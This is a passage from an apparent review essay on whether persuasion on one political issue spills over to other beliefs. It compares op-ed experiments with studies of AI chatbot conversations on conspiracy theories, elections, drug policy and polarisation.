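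The argument holds only if effects don't cancel out, either between readers or within one reader. For example, the railway article could make a reader more sceptical of hospital spending in general while also convincing them that money saved on trains should go to hospitals. If these effects cancelled out, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the article hadn't affected the reader's views on hospital spending.

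### Op-eds that changed opinions on their own subject

Coppock and Green used four published libertarian opinion pieces in their main test. Randal O'Toole argued in *Newsweek*, after a fatal train crash, that user fees, not taxes, should pay for transport. Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax of 14.5 per cent in *The Wall Street Journal*. Michael Cannon and Christopher Preble argued in *The New York Times* that the government should give veterans money for private insurance. Thaya Knight defended Wall Street in *USA Today*. Each participant read one of these pieces or none, then answered 16 questions, four on each subject.

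The researchers ran the experiment on three groups. The first came from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The second was a political "elite" of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers, 97 per cent of whom read the news at least daily. The third came from Lucid, a company that supplies survey respondents. It served as a preregistered replication, meaning the researchers had publicly recorded their plan in advance.

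| Sample | People | Average effect on target issue | Average effect on non-target issues | Spillover ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.42 SD | 0.004 SD | 0.8% | −8.1% to 8.7% |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 SD | 0.01 SD | 6.4% | −25.7% to 26.2% |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.245 SD | −0.02 SD | −9.4% | −24% to 5% |
| All three | 7,706 | | | 1.4% | −8% to 6% |

Across the three samples, 39 of the 48 effects on target issues were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. Only 9 of the 144 effects on non-target issues were significant, and chance alone would produce about 7. After a standard correction for running so many tests, 35 of the target effects and none of the non-target effects remained significant.

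The pooled ratio of 1.4 per cent may be missing a minus sign, because weighting the three samples by their precision gives about −1 per cent, with almost exactly the published interval. The sign makes no practical difference, since the interval easily includes zero either way. The upper end of the interval matters more, because it implies that an article that moved people 0.42 SD on its own subject would move them at most about 0.025 SD on the others.

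Answers to some of the non-target questions should have been easy to change. The survey asked how many cents of every dollar the government wastes on transport, and asked the same about veterans' benefits. O'Toole's article describes Boston spending $2 billion to extend a light-rail line while its existing system went without repairs. A reader who concluded that governments waste money could easily have raised their estimate for veterans' benefits too, but no such effect remained after the correction.

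Coppock and Green interviewed the MTurk participants again after 10 and 30 days, and the elite participants after 10 days. The effects on target issues had faded somewhat but were still significant, while those on non-target issues were still very close to zero. These results give little support to the idea that spillover is delayed because people need time to work out the implications, much as it takes a few steps to appear in Friedkin's model.

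It's less obvious how much spillover to expect. If the correlation between two subjects came entirely from one opinion driving the other, moving the first by 1 SD would move the second by a fraction of an SD roughly equal to the correlation. The average correlation between questions on different subjects was 0.22 among the elite, 0.06 on MTurk and zero on Lucid, and the experiment can't rule out spillover of that size in any of the three samples. But single survey questions are noisy, which lowers correlations. Dividing by the average correlation between questions on the same subject, 0.39 among the elite and 0.30 on MTurk, roughly corrects for this. The expected ratios then rise to 0.56 and 0.20, each more than twice the top of its sample's interval. By this crude benchmark, less than half of the link between subjects could come from one opinion driving another.

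None of this tells us much about sorting, because the op-eds pushed everyone in the same libertarian direction.

### Tests with closer issues

People may have had no reason to connect railways with Wall Street, so Coppock and Green also tested issues that seem more closely related. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random group, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". Those extra words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a replication with almost 3,000 people.

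Everyone then answered four related questions. One was whether local officials with religious objections should have to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. The others covered a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, football coaches leading players in Christian prayer, and compulsory daily prayer in public schools. Answers to all these questions correlated with each other and with answers to the employment question at 0.3 to 0.7, much more strongly than answers about the op-ed subjects did.

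Coppock and Green describe all eight non-target effects, four in each sample, as statistically insignificant, but their replication table marks one as significant. That effect ran in the unexpected direction, with people who had seen the religious wording 3.8 percentage points less likely to excuse the local officials. This might be a real reaction against the first question, but eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive by chance about a third of the time.

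A bigger problem with this experiment is that it may not have changed anybody's mind. The two groups answered different questions. Someone who consistently thinks that a church-run school should be free to choose its staff and an ordinary supermarket shouldn't would answer the two versions differently without changing any opinion. Coppock and Green themselves say that a test of dynamic constraint has to begin with a genuine change on the target issue. If there wasn't one, the lack of spillover means very little.

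In an experiment in Coppock and Green's supplementary materials, people asked about spending on "welfare" were much less supportive than people asked about spending on "aid to the poor". The "welfare" group was then slightly less supportive of government reducing income differences, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale in the first sample and 0.12 in the second. Coppock and Green treat these as null results because neither is statistically significant. But both differences are in the direction that spillover would produce, and pooling them gives a drop of about 0.15 points with a standard error of 0.06, which would be significant by the usual standard. There was no sign of an effect on support for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, so the result on income differences could still be due to chance.

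A third experiment changed a factual belief. Trump and White (2018), in *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, tested whether learning about economic inequality makes people more likely to defend the economic system, and found no evidence that it does in a main study and two replications. Coppock and Green reused the main study to look for the opposite effect. All participants saw a graph of income inequality in the United States. For one group, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, which made the changes look small. For the other, it covered a narrower range, which made the rise look dramatic. The zoomed-in graph made people 26 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had increased dramatically in the main study, and 23 points more likely in Coppock and Green's replication. If people connect inequality with unfairness, this graph should also have made them less willing to call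 the economic system fair.

Participants' belief that the system is fair fell by 0.18 SD in the original study and 0.07 SD in the replication. Neither drop is statistically significant, and Coppock and Green call them "small and close to zero". However, the target belief itself moved by only roughly 0.5 SD, so the spillover ratios are about 0.34 and 0.15. Pooling the two studies gives a drop of 0.10 SD, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 0.21 to a rise of 0.01. These data are compatible with no spillover, but also with a ratio of around 0.4, so they are far weaker evidence against dynamic constraint than the op-ed results.

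The graph does help answer one objection to the op-ed study. Op-eds may persuade only readers whose opinions are only loosely connected, and those readers would be expected to leave their other opinions unchanged. This is less plausible for the graph, which changes the answers of about a quarter of the people who see it. Coppock and Green concede that this is only a partial reply, and suggest trying to persuade the same people repeatedly until nearly all of them have changed their minds at least once.

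### Experiments that found some spillover

Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, showed roughly 3,300 people short arguments by US senators on subjects that included terrorism, crime, health care and government spending, then asked for their views on spending in several areas. The arguments mostly affected views on spending in the area they addressed, and Coppock and Green fairly cite the experiment as evidence that persuasion is narrow. But the arguments also had a limited effect on views about similar issues.

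Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) tested whether changing one attitude changes related ones. They first surveyed Americans' attitudes and used the answers to build a network in which closely related attitudes sit near each other. They based their preregistered predictions on this network. In a second survey, they randomly assigned participants to receive a message about banking, a message about another issue, or no message. The other issue was terrorism in the first experiment (3,004 people) and crime in the second (2,999). The messages changed attitudes on their target issues. Other attitudes also changed, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

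These secondary changes were small. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Brandt called them "not big" and pointed out that they are a side effect of persuasion that is itself usually weak. Brandt agreed with the interviewer's example that changing somebody's mind on gun control might cause a smaller change in their view of capital punishment, and an even smaller one in their view of taxes, a more distant issue.

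Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also found that changes on the target attitude generally accounted for the changes elsewhere, in the statistical sense that people who moved on one tended to move on the other. But the experiment randomly assigned the messages, not the change of mind, so something else could have made certain people move on both. A message about terrorism could also easily contain considerations that bear directly on crime, and such overlap would produce larger changes on issues closer in the network even if one opinion didn't affect another. Because both attitudes moved, 17 of Coppock and Green's diagrams are still possible.

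The best-known exception is a 2016 field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers went door to door and talked with voters about transgender rights. According to Coppock and Green, the conversations affected policy opinions on both transgender rights and gay rights. This could be dynamic constraint, with the change in one opinion causing the change in the other, but the conversations may also have implicitly addressed prejudice against gay people. Either way, persuasion on one issue spread to another. A long exchange with a chatbot is probably more like these visits than like reading a short newspaper article.

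### Why the results differ

How closely the issues are related is the best of the possible explanations. All three experiments that found spillover tested related issues, while the op-ed study, which found none, used issues that were barely correlated in two of its three samples. Even in the op-ed study, an article usually changed answers to several of the four questions on its own subject. Knight's defence of Wall Street, for example, is mostly about whether bankers are honest and useful. If the researchers had classified the question on bank regulation as a separate issue, they could have reported substantial spillover. The spillover ratio therefore depends partly on how researchers divide questions into issues, and a figure such as 1.4 per cent applies only to issues about as far apart as railways and Wall Street.

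The religious-exemption experiment is the main evidence against this explanation, because its issues were close and it found no effect. But it shouldn't count for much, since it may not have changed any opinions in the first place. A better counterexample is a 2017 experiment by Henning Finseraas and Andreas Kotsadam, cited by Coppock and Green, which found that contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes about them without changing views on immigration policy. Few pairs of attitudes ought to be closer. Another experiment, by Kyle Peyton in 2020, changed people's trust in government but found no effect on their support for redistribution. So closeness helps, but it isn't enough to make a change in one opinion spread to another.

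A second possible explanation, that the changes were too small to spread, doesn't fit these results. Coppock and Green reasonably expected larger target effects to produce more spillover, because a large change leaves a person's opinions further out of line with one another. But the op-eds moved MTurk participants by 0.42 SD on average, which is very large for political persuasion, and the Wall Street piece averaged nearly 0.5 SD in all three samples. The op-eds still had no measurable effect on participants' other opinions.

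People may also fail to adjust their other opinions because they don't think of them. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, turned this idea into a small model. A person has a belief $\rho_i$ on the issue they have just read about and a belief $\rho_j$ on a related issue, both between 0 and 1. They can search their memory and bring the second belief into line with the first ($a=1$) or not bother ($a=0$). Their satisfaction is

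$$U=-(1-a)\,\lambda(\rho_i-\rho_j)^2-a\,c\,k$$

where $\lambda$ is how much inconsistency bothers them and $k$ is the effort of searching. The factor $c$ is 1 if they have no help and smaller if something reminds them of the connection. Searching is worth the effort only if the gap between the two beliefs is larger than $\sqrt{ck/\lambda}$.

For example, if $\lambda=1$ and $k=0.09$, people ignore any gap below 0.3. A reminder of the connection between the issues that cuts the effort to a quarter lowers this threshold to 0.15. An article that opened a gap of 0.2 would cause no spillover without the reminder and complete spillover with it. If the model is right, experimenters have been finding no spillover because they never mention the connection.

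Keskintürk tested whether changing beliefs about one subject changes beliefs about a related one, in an experiment with 2,414 Americans split into five groups. Two groups saw information about income inequality, two saw an animation about social mobility (people's chances of becoming richer or poorer), and the fifth was a control group. In each pair, one group also read that some experts think inequality and mobility may be connected. In all four groups, the information strongly changed beliefs about its own subject but had no detectable effect on beliefs about the other, whether or not people read about the possible connection.

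This weakens the memory explanation but probably doesn't rule it out. With the reminder, the estimates were in the expected direction, and Keskintürk describes them as "highly imprecise". The reminder was also rather weak. After the inequality graph, participants read that inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility", with no indication of whether more inequality goes with more mobility or less. When Keskintürk later showed participants their own answers on the two subjects, most said the answers were consistent. People who see no contradiction between two opinions have no reason to change either, however easily they recall both.

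The remaining issue is statistical power. The five groups averaged about 480 people each, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 SD on a single question. If the information moved its target belief by 0.5 SD, the experiment could reliably detect only a spillover ratio of about 36 per cent or more. The op-ed study could reliably detect a ratio of about 10 per cent because it pooled thousands of people and a dozen non-target questions for each article. With a single question and a target effect of 0.3 SD, detecting a ratio of 5 per cent would take about 70,000 people in each group.

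Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt measured attitudes before the experiment as well as after it, which made small effects easier to detect. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones improves precision about as much as doubling the sample. Some of the disagreement between studies could therefore arise because one team was able to detect effects that others would miss. All the results are consistent with spillover that is practically zero between loosely related issues and small but real between closely related ones.

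Even that might be too generous, because many such trials may go unpublished. Keskintürk knows at least a dozen other researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and says that almost all of them leave these trials unpublished. Keskintürk initially decided not to try publishing this experiment and posted it online for anyone to use. An abstract of it, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, has since appeared as a preprint.

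The network models also predict that opinions with many strong connections are harder to change, which could be another reason for weak spillover. *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this, one on 890 conservatives and two on about 1,300 liberals each. They used moral reframing, which is arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. It worked in 9 of 12 attempts, and attitudes at the centre of the network were no harder to change than those at the edge. This counts against a basic prediction of the models, including the one Brandt helped to develop.

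### How opinions line up without moving together

The elite participants in Coppock and Green's experiments held much more consistent opinions than the other participants, yet when an op-ed changed one of their opinions, their other opinions stayed the same. Coppock and Green point out that this leaves unexplained how elites came to hold consistent opinions, if not by applying the lesson of one issue to the next.

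Even elites may adopt each opinion from their party separately, much as Converse thought ordinary voters do. If party correlates at 0.5 with each of two opinions and nothing else links them, the opinions will correlate at 0.25, close to the 0.22 among the elite participants.

In a related experiment that Brandt described to the Niskanen Center, participants read about a farm subsidy policy that they knew nothing about. Some learned that Democrats liked it, some that Republicans did, and others got no party information. Partisans liked the policy better when their own party supported it, as usual. The party information also changed which of their other attitudes they thought the policy went with, for almost all the attitudes in the study.

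People can also use one issue to decide whom to trust on another. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports experiments that paired an argument about a trade treaty or a tax reform with the same source's stance on abortion or transgender rights. Disagreement on the moral issue affected how persuasive people found the economic argument. There was little evidence of the reverse, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about abortion than about trade treaties. If people resist economic arguments from those they disagree with about abortion, and accept them from those they agree with, their economic views will gradually line up with their views on abortion, without a change in one opinion causing a change in the other.

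Coppock and Green suggest that political elites are consistent because other people criticise them when they aren't. To see whether pointing out contradictions could make people more consistent, they asked participants whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more. They then asked about federal spending on education. Between a quarter and a third of participants contradicted themselves, usually by wanting a smaller government that spent more on education. The researchers politely pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people and asked about education again.

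Everyone in this group then answered questions on five other kinds of spending: Social Security, Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people), health care for low-income families, defence and foreign aid. The average answer could range from −1, for cutting all five, to +1, for increasing all five. Among people who preferred a smaller government, those who had not heard about their contradiction averaged 0.32 in the first sample and 0.23 in the second. Hearing about it lowered the average by 0.17 and 0.15, more than half in both cases. Those who preferred a larger government seemed to move the other way, but there were too few of them to be sure.

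This is a much bigger effect on unmentioned issues than any of the op-eds had. Keskintürk's reminder that two subjects were connected had no detectable effect. Telling people that they have contradicted themselves may be more effective because it's embarrassing. But embarrassed people might give more consistent answers for the rest of the survey without changing their minds, and Coppock and Green measured the effect immediately. They also ran this experiment on ordinary respondents, so it can't show that the elite participants were consistent because of criticism. That explanation does fit with their habits, since 64 per cent of them talk about politics with family, friends or colleagues at least once a day, and presumably somebody notices when they contradict themselves.

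## Experiments on whether AI conversations change undiscussed beliefs

Most of the experiments in the previous section gave people something short to read. A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for an opinion and answer their objections, so it might change more of what that person thinks. Researchers have often measured how a conversation affects opinions on the issue discussed, but much less often on other issues. The results so far show clear spillover between conspiracy theories, and some between closely related drug policies.

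### How much a conversation changes opinion on its own subject

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, raised them by about 6. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

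Experiments published in 2026 found slightly larger effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, while AI models moved them about 13. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Most of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI, which raised their effect to 9.7 points, still about 4 points below the AI's.

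The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the 2025 experiments, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to rely on information. This reliance on information is a reason to expect little spillover. In Banisch and Olbrich's model, an argument changes opinion on a second issue only if it also bears on that issue, and most facts about rent control don't bear on other issues.

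More than half of the effect wears off within weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from one of their 2025 experiments after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. They compared each person's immediate change in candidate preference with the same person's later change, and estimated that about a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. A direct comparison of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups gave about a quarter, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So if spillover takes time to develop, as it does in some of the simulations, it has to do so while the original effect is shrinking.

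### Spillover between conspiracy theories

The best evidence that an AI conversation can change undiscussed beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They first asked Americans to rate 15 well-known conspiracy theories from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The list included claims that NASA staged the Moon landings, that members of the British royal family had Princess Diana killed, and that Coca-Cola switched to a worse recipe to increase demand for the old one.

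Participants then described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against that theory with a randomly chosen 60 per cent of them, over three rounds that took about eight minutes. The others chatted with the same model about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Afterwards, everyone rated their own theory and the 15 well-known ones again. The analysis covered 774 people.

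In Costello and colleagues' study, belief in the discussed theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Belief in the undiscussed theories fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 points in the control group, a difference of 4.69 points. Dividing 4.69 by 16.8 gives a spillover ratio of about 28 per cent, which Costello and colleagues do not report themselves. Their confidence intervals imply a range of very roughly 19 to 37 per cent, far above the 1.4 per cent in Coppock and Green's op-ed study.

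About a third of the 4.69 points comes from the rise in the control group, though there is no obvious reason for a chat about firefighters to make people believe in more conspiracies. Perhaps writing several paragraphs in defence of one conspiracy theory makes others seem more plausible. The treatment group did this too, so in that case the control group's rise belongs in the comparison. If the rise was due to chance, the ratio would be closer to 18 per cent.

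The 28 per cent figure may be too low, because participants all believed the theory they discussed but rated the 15 well-known theories only about 38 on average. Someone who rates the faked Moon landings at 5 can't go much lower. Costello and colleagues therefore looked at the undiscussed theories that each person had initially rated above 50. Belief in these fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 in the control group. Some decline is normal here, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time. The difference between the groups is 6.07 points, which makes the ratio about 36 per cent.

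Some of the "undiscussed" theories may have come up in the conversations. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the 15 theories with each participant's description of their own conspiracy theory, and removed any that matched, an average of 0.71 per person. However, GPT-4 checked only the description, not the conversation that followed. A chat about the Kennedy assassination could easily turn to the CIA, and from there to the theory that US agencies killed Martin Luther King.

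The spillover lasted much longer than the effects on political opinions. Two months later, the treatment group's belief in the undiscussed theories was still 2.46 points below its starting level. For the theories that people had initially believed, the difference from the control group was still 5.34 points, nearly nine-tenths of the original difference. Belief in the discussed theory had not significantly recovered either. A second study, with 1,553 people, confirmed the effect on the discussed theory, at 12.3 points. The researchers left out the 15 well-known theories, so the 28 per cent figure comes from a single experiment.

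An AI can also increase general conspiracy belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The first of three experiments used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate information. It was still about as effective at arguing against conspiracies, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.8 points.

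Before and after each conversation, participants answered 15 questions about conspiracies in general. In all three experiments, general conspiracy belief rose after the AI argued for a theory and fell after it argued against one. Both changes were small in the two experiments with the standard model. These experiments had no control group that talked about something neutral, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. In the 2024 experiment, general conspiracy belief rose even after chats about pets and firefighters. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because any increase that would have happened anyway should have affected both.

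For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then talked to a second AI that corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief in the discussed theory by 17.7 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. The researchers then asked only about that theory, so the experiment doesn't show whether general conspiracy belief also came back down.

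Even spillover this strong would do little to sort the public into opposing camps if the direction of persuasion were random. Suppose beliefs in two conspiracies correlate at 0.38. A chatbot raises belief in the first by 0.4 SD and in the second by 0.1 SD among a random half of the population, and lowers both by the same amounts among the other half. The correlation rises only to about 0.39. The chatbot would have to push believers up and sceptics down to have a larger effect.

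### Candidates, parties and drug laws

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of political belief, so opinions on ordinary policies may not respond in the same way. Lin and colleagues' election experiments seem like a natural place to check. In the United States, Canada and Poland, they had AI models argue for one of two candidates, usually by discussing the policy issue that mattered most to the participant. People who talked to models favouring opposing candidates ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States and about 10 points apart in Canada and Poland.

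These experiments can't show whether policy views changed along with candidate preference, because the researchers didn't measure policy views after the conversation. They asked about candidates, voting plans, trust in AI, and warmth toward the parties or their voters. For example, they didn't test whether a Canadian whom the AI won over to Mark Carney in a conversation about housing also moved closer to Carney's position on climate change.

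Warmth ratings did change in two of the three countries. Canadians who talked to the model supporting Carney felt 2.2 points warmer toward the Liberals than those who talked to the model supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The Poilievre group felt 3.9 points warmer toward the Conservatives than the Carney group did. In Poland, warmth toward each candidate's voters differed by about 5 points in the expected direction. There was no detectable difference in the United States, but the effect on candidate preference was much smaller there. If warmth had changed in the same proportion to candidate preference as in Canada, the American differences would have been about 0.6 and 1.1 points, and the data can't rule out either. Converse described this kind of change in feelings about a party. But this is spillover between very closely related attitudes, since most people who come to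 prefer a party's leader will probably also like the party more.

Lin and colleagues' smaller experiment on drug policy is more informative. In 2024, Massachusetts voted on whether to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. The researchers had an AI discuss the proposal with about 500 people and then asked them about several related policies. Of the 193 people without a strong initial view, some talked to a model arguing for a yes vote and the rest to one arguing for a no vote. The table shows how far apart the two groups' views were afterwards, on scales from 0 to 100. The last column gives each difference divided by the difference on the ballot proposal.

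| Opinion | Difference between the groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot proposal on psychedelics | 22.7 points | |
| Legalising psychedelics | 16.1 | 71% |
| Legalising drugs in general | 8.9 | 39% |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | 5.3 | 23% |
| Legalising cannabis | 2.6 (not significant) | 12% |
| State versus federal drug legalisation | 0.0 (not significant) | 0% |

The effect shrinks as the question gets further from psychedelics, which resembles what Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found with written messages. Part of the change in views on drugs in general is hardly spillover, because psychedelics are drugs, and anyone who wants to legalise one more drug should score higher on the general question. The change for synthetic drugs is harder to explain this way. Views on cannabis may have changed less because Massachusetts had already legalised it and people had made up their minds.

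Averaging the rows for drugs in general, synthetic drugs and cannabis gives a ratio of 25 per cent. The researchers also had the AI argue against the initial position of people with strong views, and compared these people with control groups. The same calculation gives 21 per cent for strong opponents of the proposal and 32 per cent for strong supporters, although none of the individual spillover effects in these two groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. All three figures are close to the 28 per cent for conspiracy theories. This match is weak evidence, because the samples are small and the model may well have mentioned other drugs, but it suggests that changes in policy opinions can spill over about as much as changes in conspiracy beliefs when the policies are this closely related.

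Effects on distantly related policies are much harder to study. The large experiments by Hackenburg's teams measured how much AI changed opinions on the issue under discussion, not how far the persuasion spread to other issues. If a conversation moves opinion on the discussed issue by 13 points, and opinion on a loosely related issue moves 1.4 per cent as much, the second shift is about 0.2 points. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need more than 400,000 people in each to detect that shift reliably. If the other issue moved 28 per cent as much, the shift would be 3.6 points, and about 1,100 people in each group would be enough.

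### Actions as well as opinions

A conversation can also change what people do, and this is surprisingly separate from changing what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The experiments involved 14,779 people.

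The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These correlations compare versions of the treatment, not individual people, so we can't infer from them whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also imprecise. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

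The results for particular strategies and groups make the separation between changing opinions and changing behaviour more convincing. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Changes in opinion were concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and effects on behaviour among those who had. The AI seems to have persuaded non-supporters and got existing supporters to act on what they already thought.

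A supporter who signs a petition without changing their mind has no new opinion to spread to other issues, so dynamic constraint doesn't apply. But signing may expose them to further persuasion, because people had to agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Someone who signs a petition on nuclear disarmament might then spend months reading the same group's views on military spending and foreign policy. A questionnaire straight after the conversation would miss any change on those issues that the conversation eventually led to.

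### Why conspiracy beliefs might spread further than most policy opinions

People's answers on the 15 theories in the 2024 experiment are correlated, even though the theories have little to do with each other on the surface. Learning that NASA did land on the Moon, for example, gives you no information about Coca-Cola's recipe. The scale's reliability of 0.90 implies an average correlation of about 0.38 between answers on any two theories, which is well above the average correlation between the op-ed subjects in any of Coppock and Green's samples.

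One explanation is that a single disposition, such as distrust of official accounts, underlies all of these beliefs. If losing an argument about the Kennedy assassination makes someone a little less distrustful in general, every other conspiracy theory will seem a little less likely. This would be dynamic constraint in Coppock and Green's sense. Views on railways and veterans' health care may not share a disposition of comparable strength.

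If the disposition explanation is right and people become less suspicious in general, they should also become less willing to believe in conspiracies that really happened. Costello and colleagues included three of these in their questionnaire: the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, a military plan called Operation Northwoods, and a tobacco industry conspiracy. They calculated how much more each person believed the true conspiracies than the false ones. The AI conversations increased this gap by 1.46 points relative to the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

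Costello and colleagues treat the 1.5-point growth in the gap between belief in true and false conspiracy theories as a hopeful sign that people were getting better at telling them apart. But belief in the false theories had fallen by about 4.7 points relative to the control group, so belief in the true ones must have fallen by around 3. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from slightly different analyses, but it suggests that well over half of the spillover was a general loss of suspicion, which also made people less accurate about real conspiracies. Costello and colleagues point out that the true statements appeared in a block of mostly false ones, which can lead people to give similar answers to everything. If that happened, careless answering explains some of the drop in belief in the true theories.

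Another possibility is that the AI used arguments that apply to conspiracy theories in general. For example, thousands of people rarely keep a secret for decades, which counts against both faked Moon landings and a plot behind the 9/11 attacks. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and it rated the AI as encouraging critical thinking to at least a moderate extent in 99 per cent of conversations. Nobody systematically checked these classifications against human judgements. An AI arguing for a conspiracy could also use general points, such as that governments have lied before, which would fit the upward spillover in the 2026 experiments.

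However, if the AI had taught people to weigh evidence better, belief in the true conspiracies should have fallen much less than it apparently did. A cruder general lesson, such as "official explanations are usually right", would lower belief in both true and false conspiracies. It would also be very hard to distinguish from a change in disposition, since accepting it more or less means becoming less suspicious. An experiment could partly separate the two by telling one chatbot to use only facts about the event being discussed and another to use only general arguments. Spillover from the first chatbot would mean that general arguments aren't necessary for spillover.

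Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. They rated 15 conspiracy theories, had an AI try to talk them out of a different one, and then rated the same 15 again, all within about half an hour. They could easily have realised that the researchers hoped for lower ratings. A participant trying to be helpful would lower their ratings of anything that looked like a conspiracy theory, including the true ones, and would raise them all if the AI had argued in favour of the theory it discussed.

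Some of the immediate effect probably comes from participants guessing the study's purpose and trying to help, but this doesn't fit well with nearly nine-tenths of the difference lasting two months on the theories people had initially believed. Participants would have had to remember the purpose and still want to help, although hearing the same questions from the same researchers might have reminded them. The drug policy experiment also counts against this explanation. After a conversation in favour of legalising psychedelics, participants could easily guess that supporting legal cannabis would help too, yet opinions on cannabis barely moved. A better test would have a different survey company ask about the undiscussed beliefs weeks later, with no visible link to the original study.

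The disposition explanation fits the existing results best, although general arguments could be changing the disposition. A similar disposition may still underlie political opinions. Trust in government is an obvious candidate, since it plausibly affects views on taxes, regulation and public health, and a long conversation might change it. However, Peyton's null result on redistribution counts against this.

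## Experiments on whether AI conversations push groups apart

Conversations with an AI can bring groups closer together or push them apart, depending mainly on which side the AI takes with each user. Suppose one voter's support for a policy is 30 on a 0–100 scale, another's is 70, and an AI can move either voter by 5 points. If it argues against each voter's view, they end up at 35 and 65, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. If it argues for the policy with both, they end up at 35 and 75, still 40 apart. If it argues for what each already thinks, they end up at 25 and 75, and the gap grows to 50.

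The experiments roughly fit this arithmetic, except that AI has been better at narrowing gaps than at widening them.

### Arguing against each user

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used GPT-4o to move people toward the middle. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans said how much the US should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), where 4 meant keeping the current level. Walter excluded anyone who chose 4. In a six-minute chat, the treatment group's bot argued for the current level, using different arguments for people who wanted more support and people who wanted less. The control group also discussed Ukraine with a bot, which Walter had instructed to make people feel validated in their opinions.

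Walter's main measure of polarisation is the average distance from 4, the midpoint of the scale, so answers of 1 and 7 both count as 3. This distance fell by 0.39 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Walter calls this a reduction of about 20 percentage points, which probably means 20 per cent of the starting distance, since 0.39 is only 13 per cent of the maximum. This measures how extreme answers are rather than how divided people are, and it would fall if everybody moved from 6 to 5. But the gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers also shrank by 15 per cent in the treatment group, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and didn't change in the control group.

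About a month later, Walter recontacted the participants with what looked like an unrelated survey, and 70 per cent of them answered. The effect was still statistically significant. It came from a minority of participants, since most in both groups gave the same answer before and after the chat. Feelings toward people with very different opinions didn't improve, although participants said they understood such people better.

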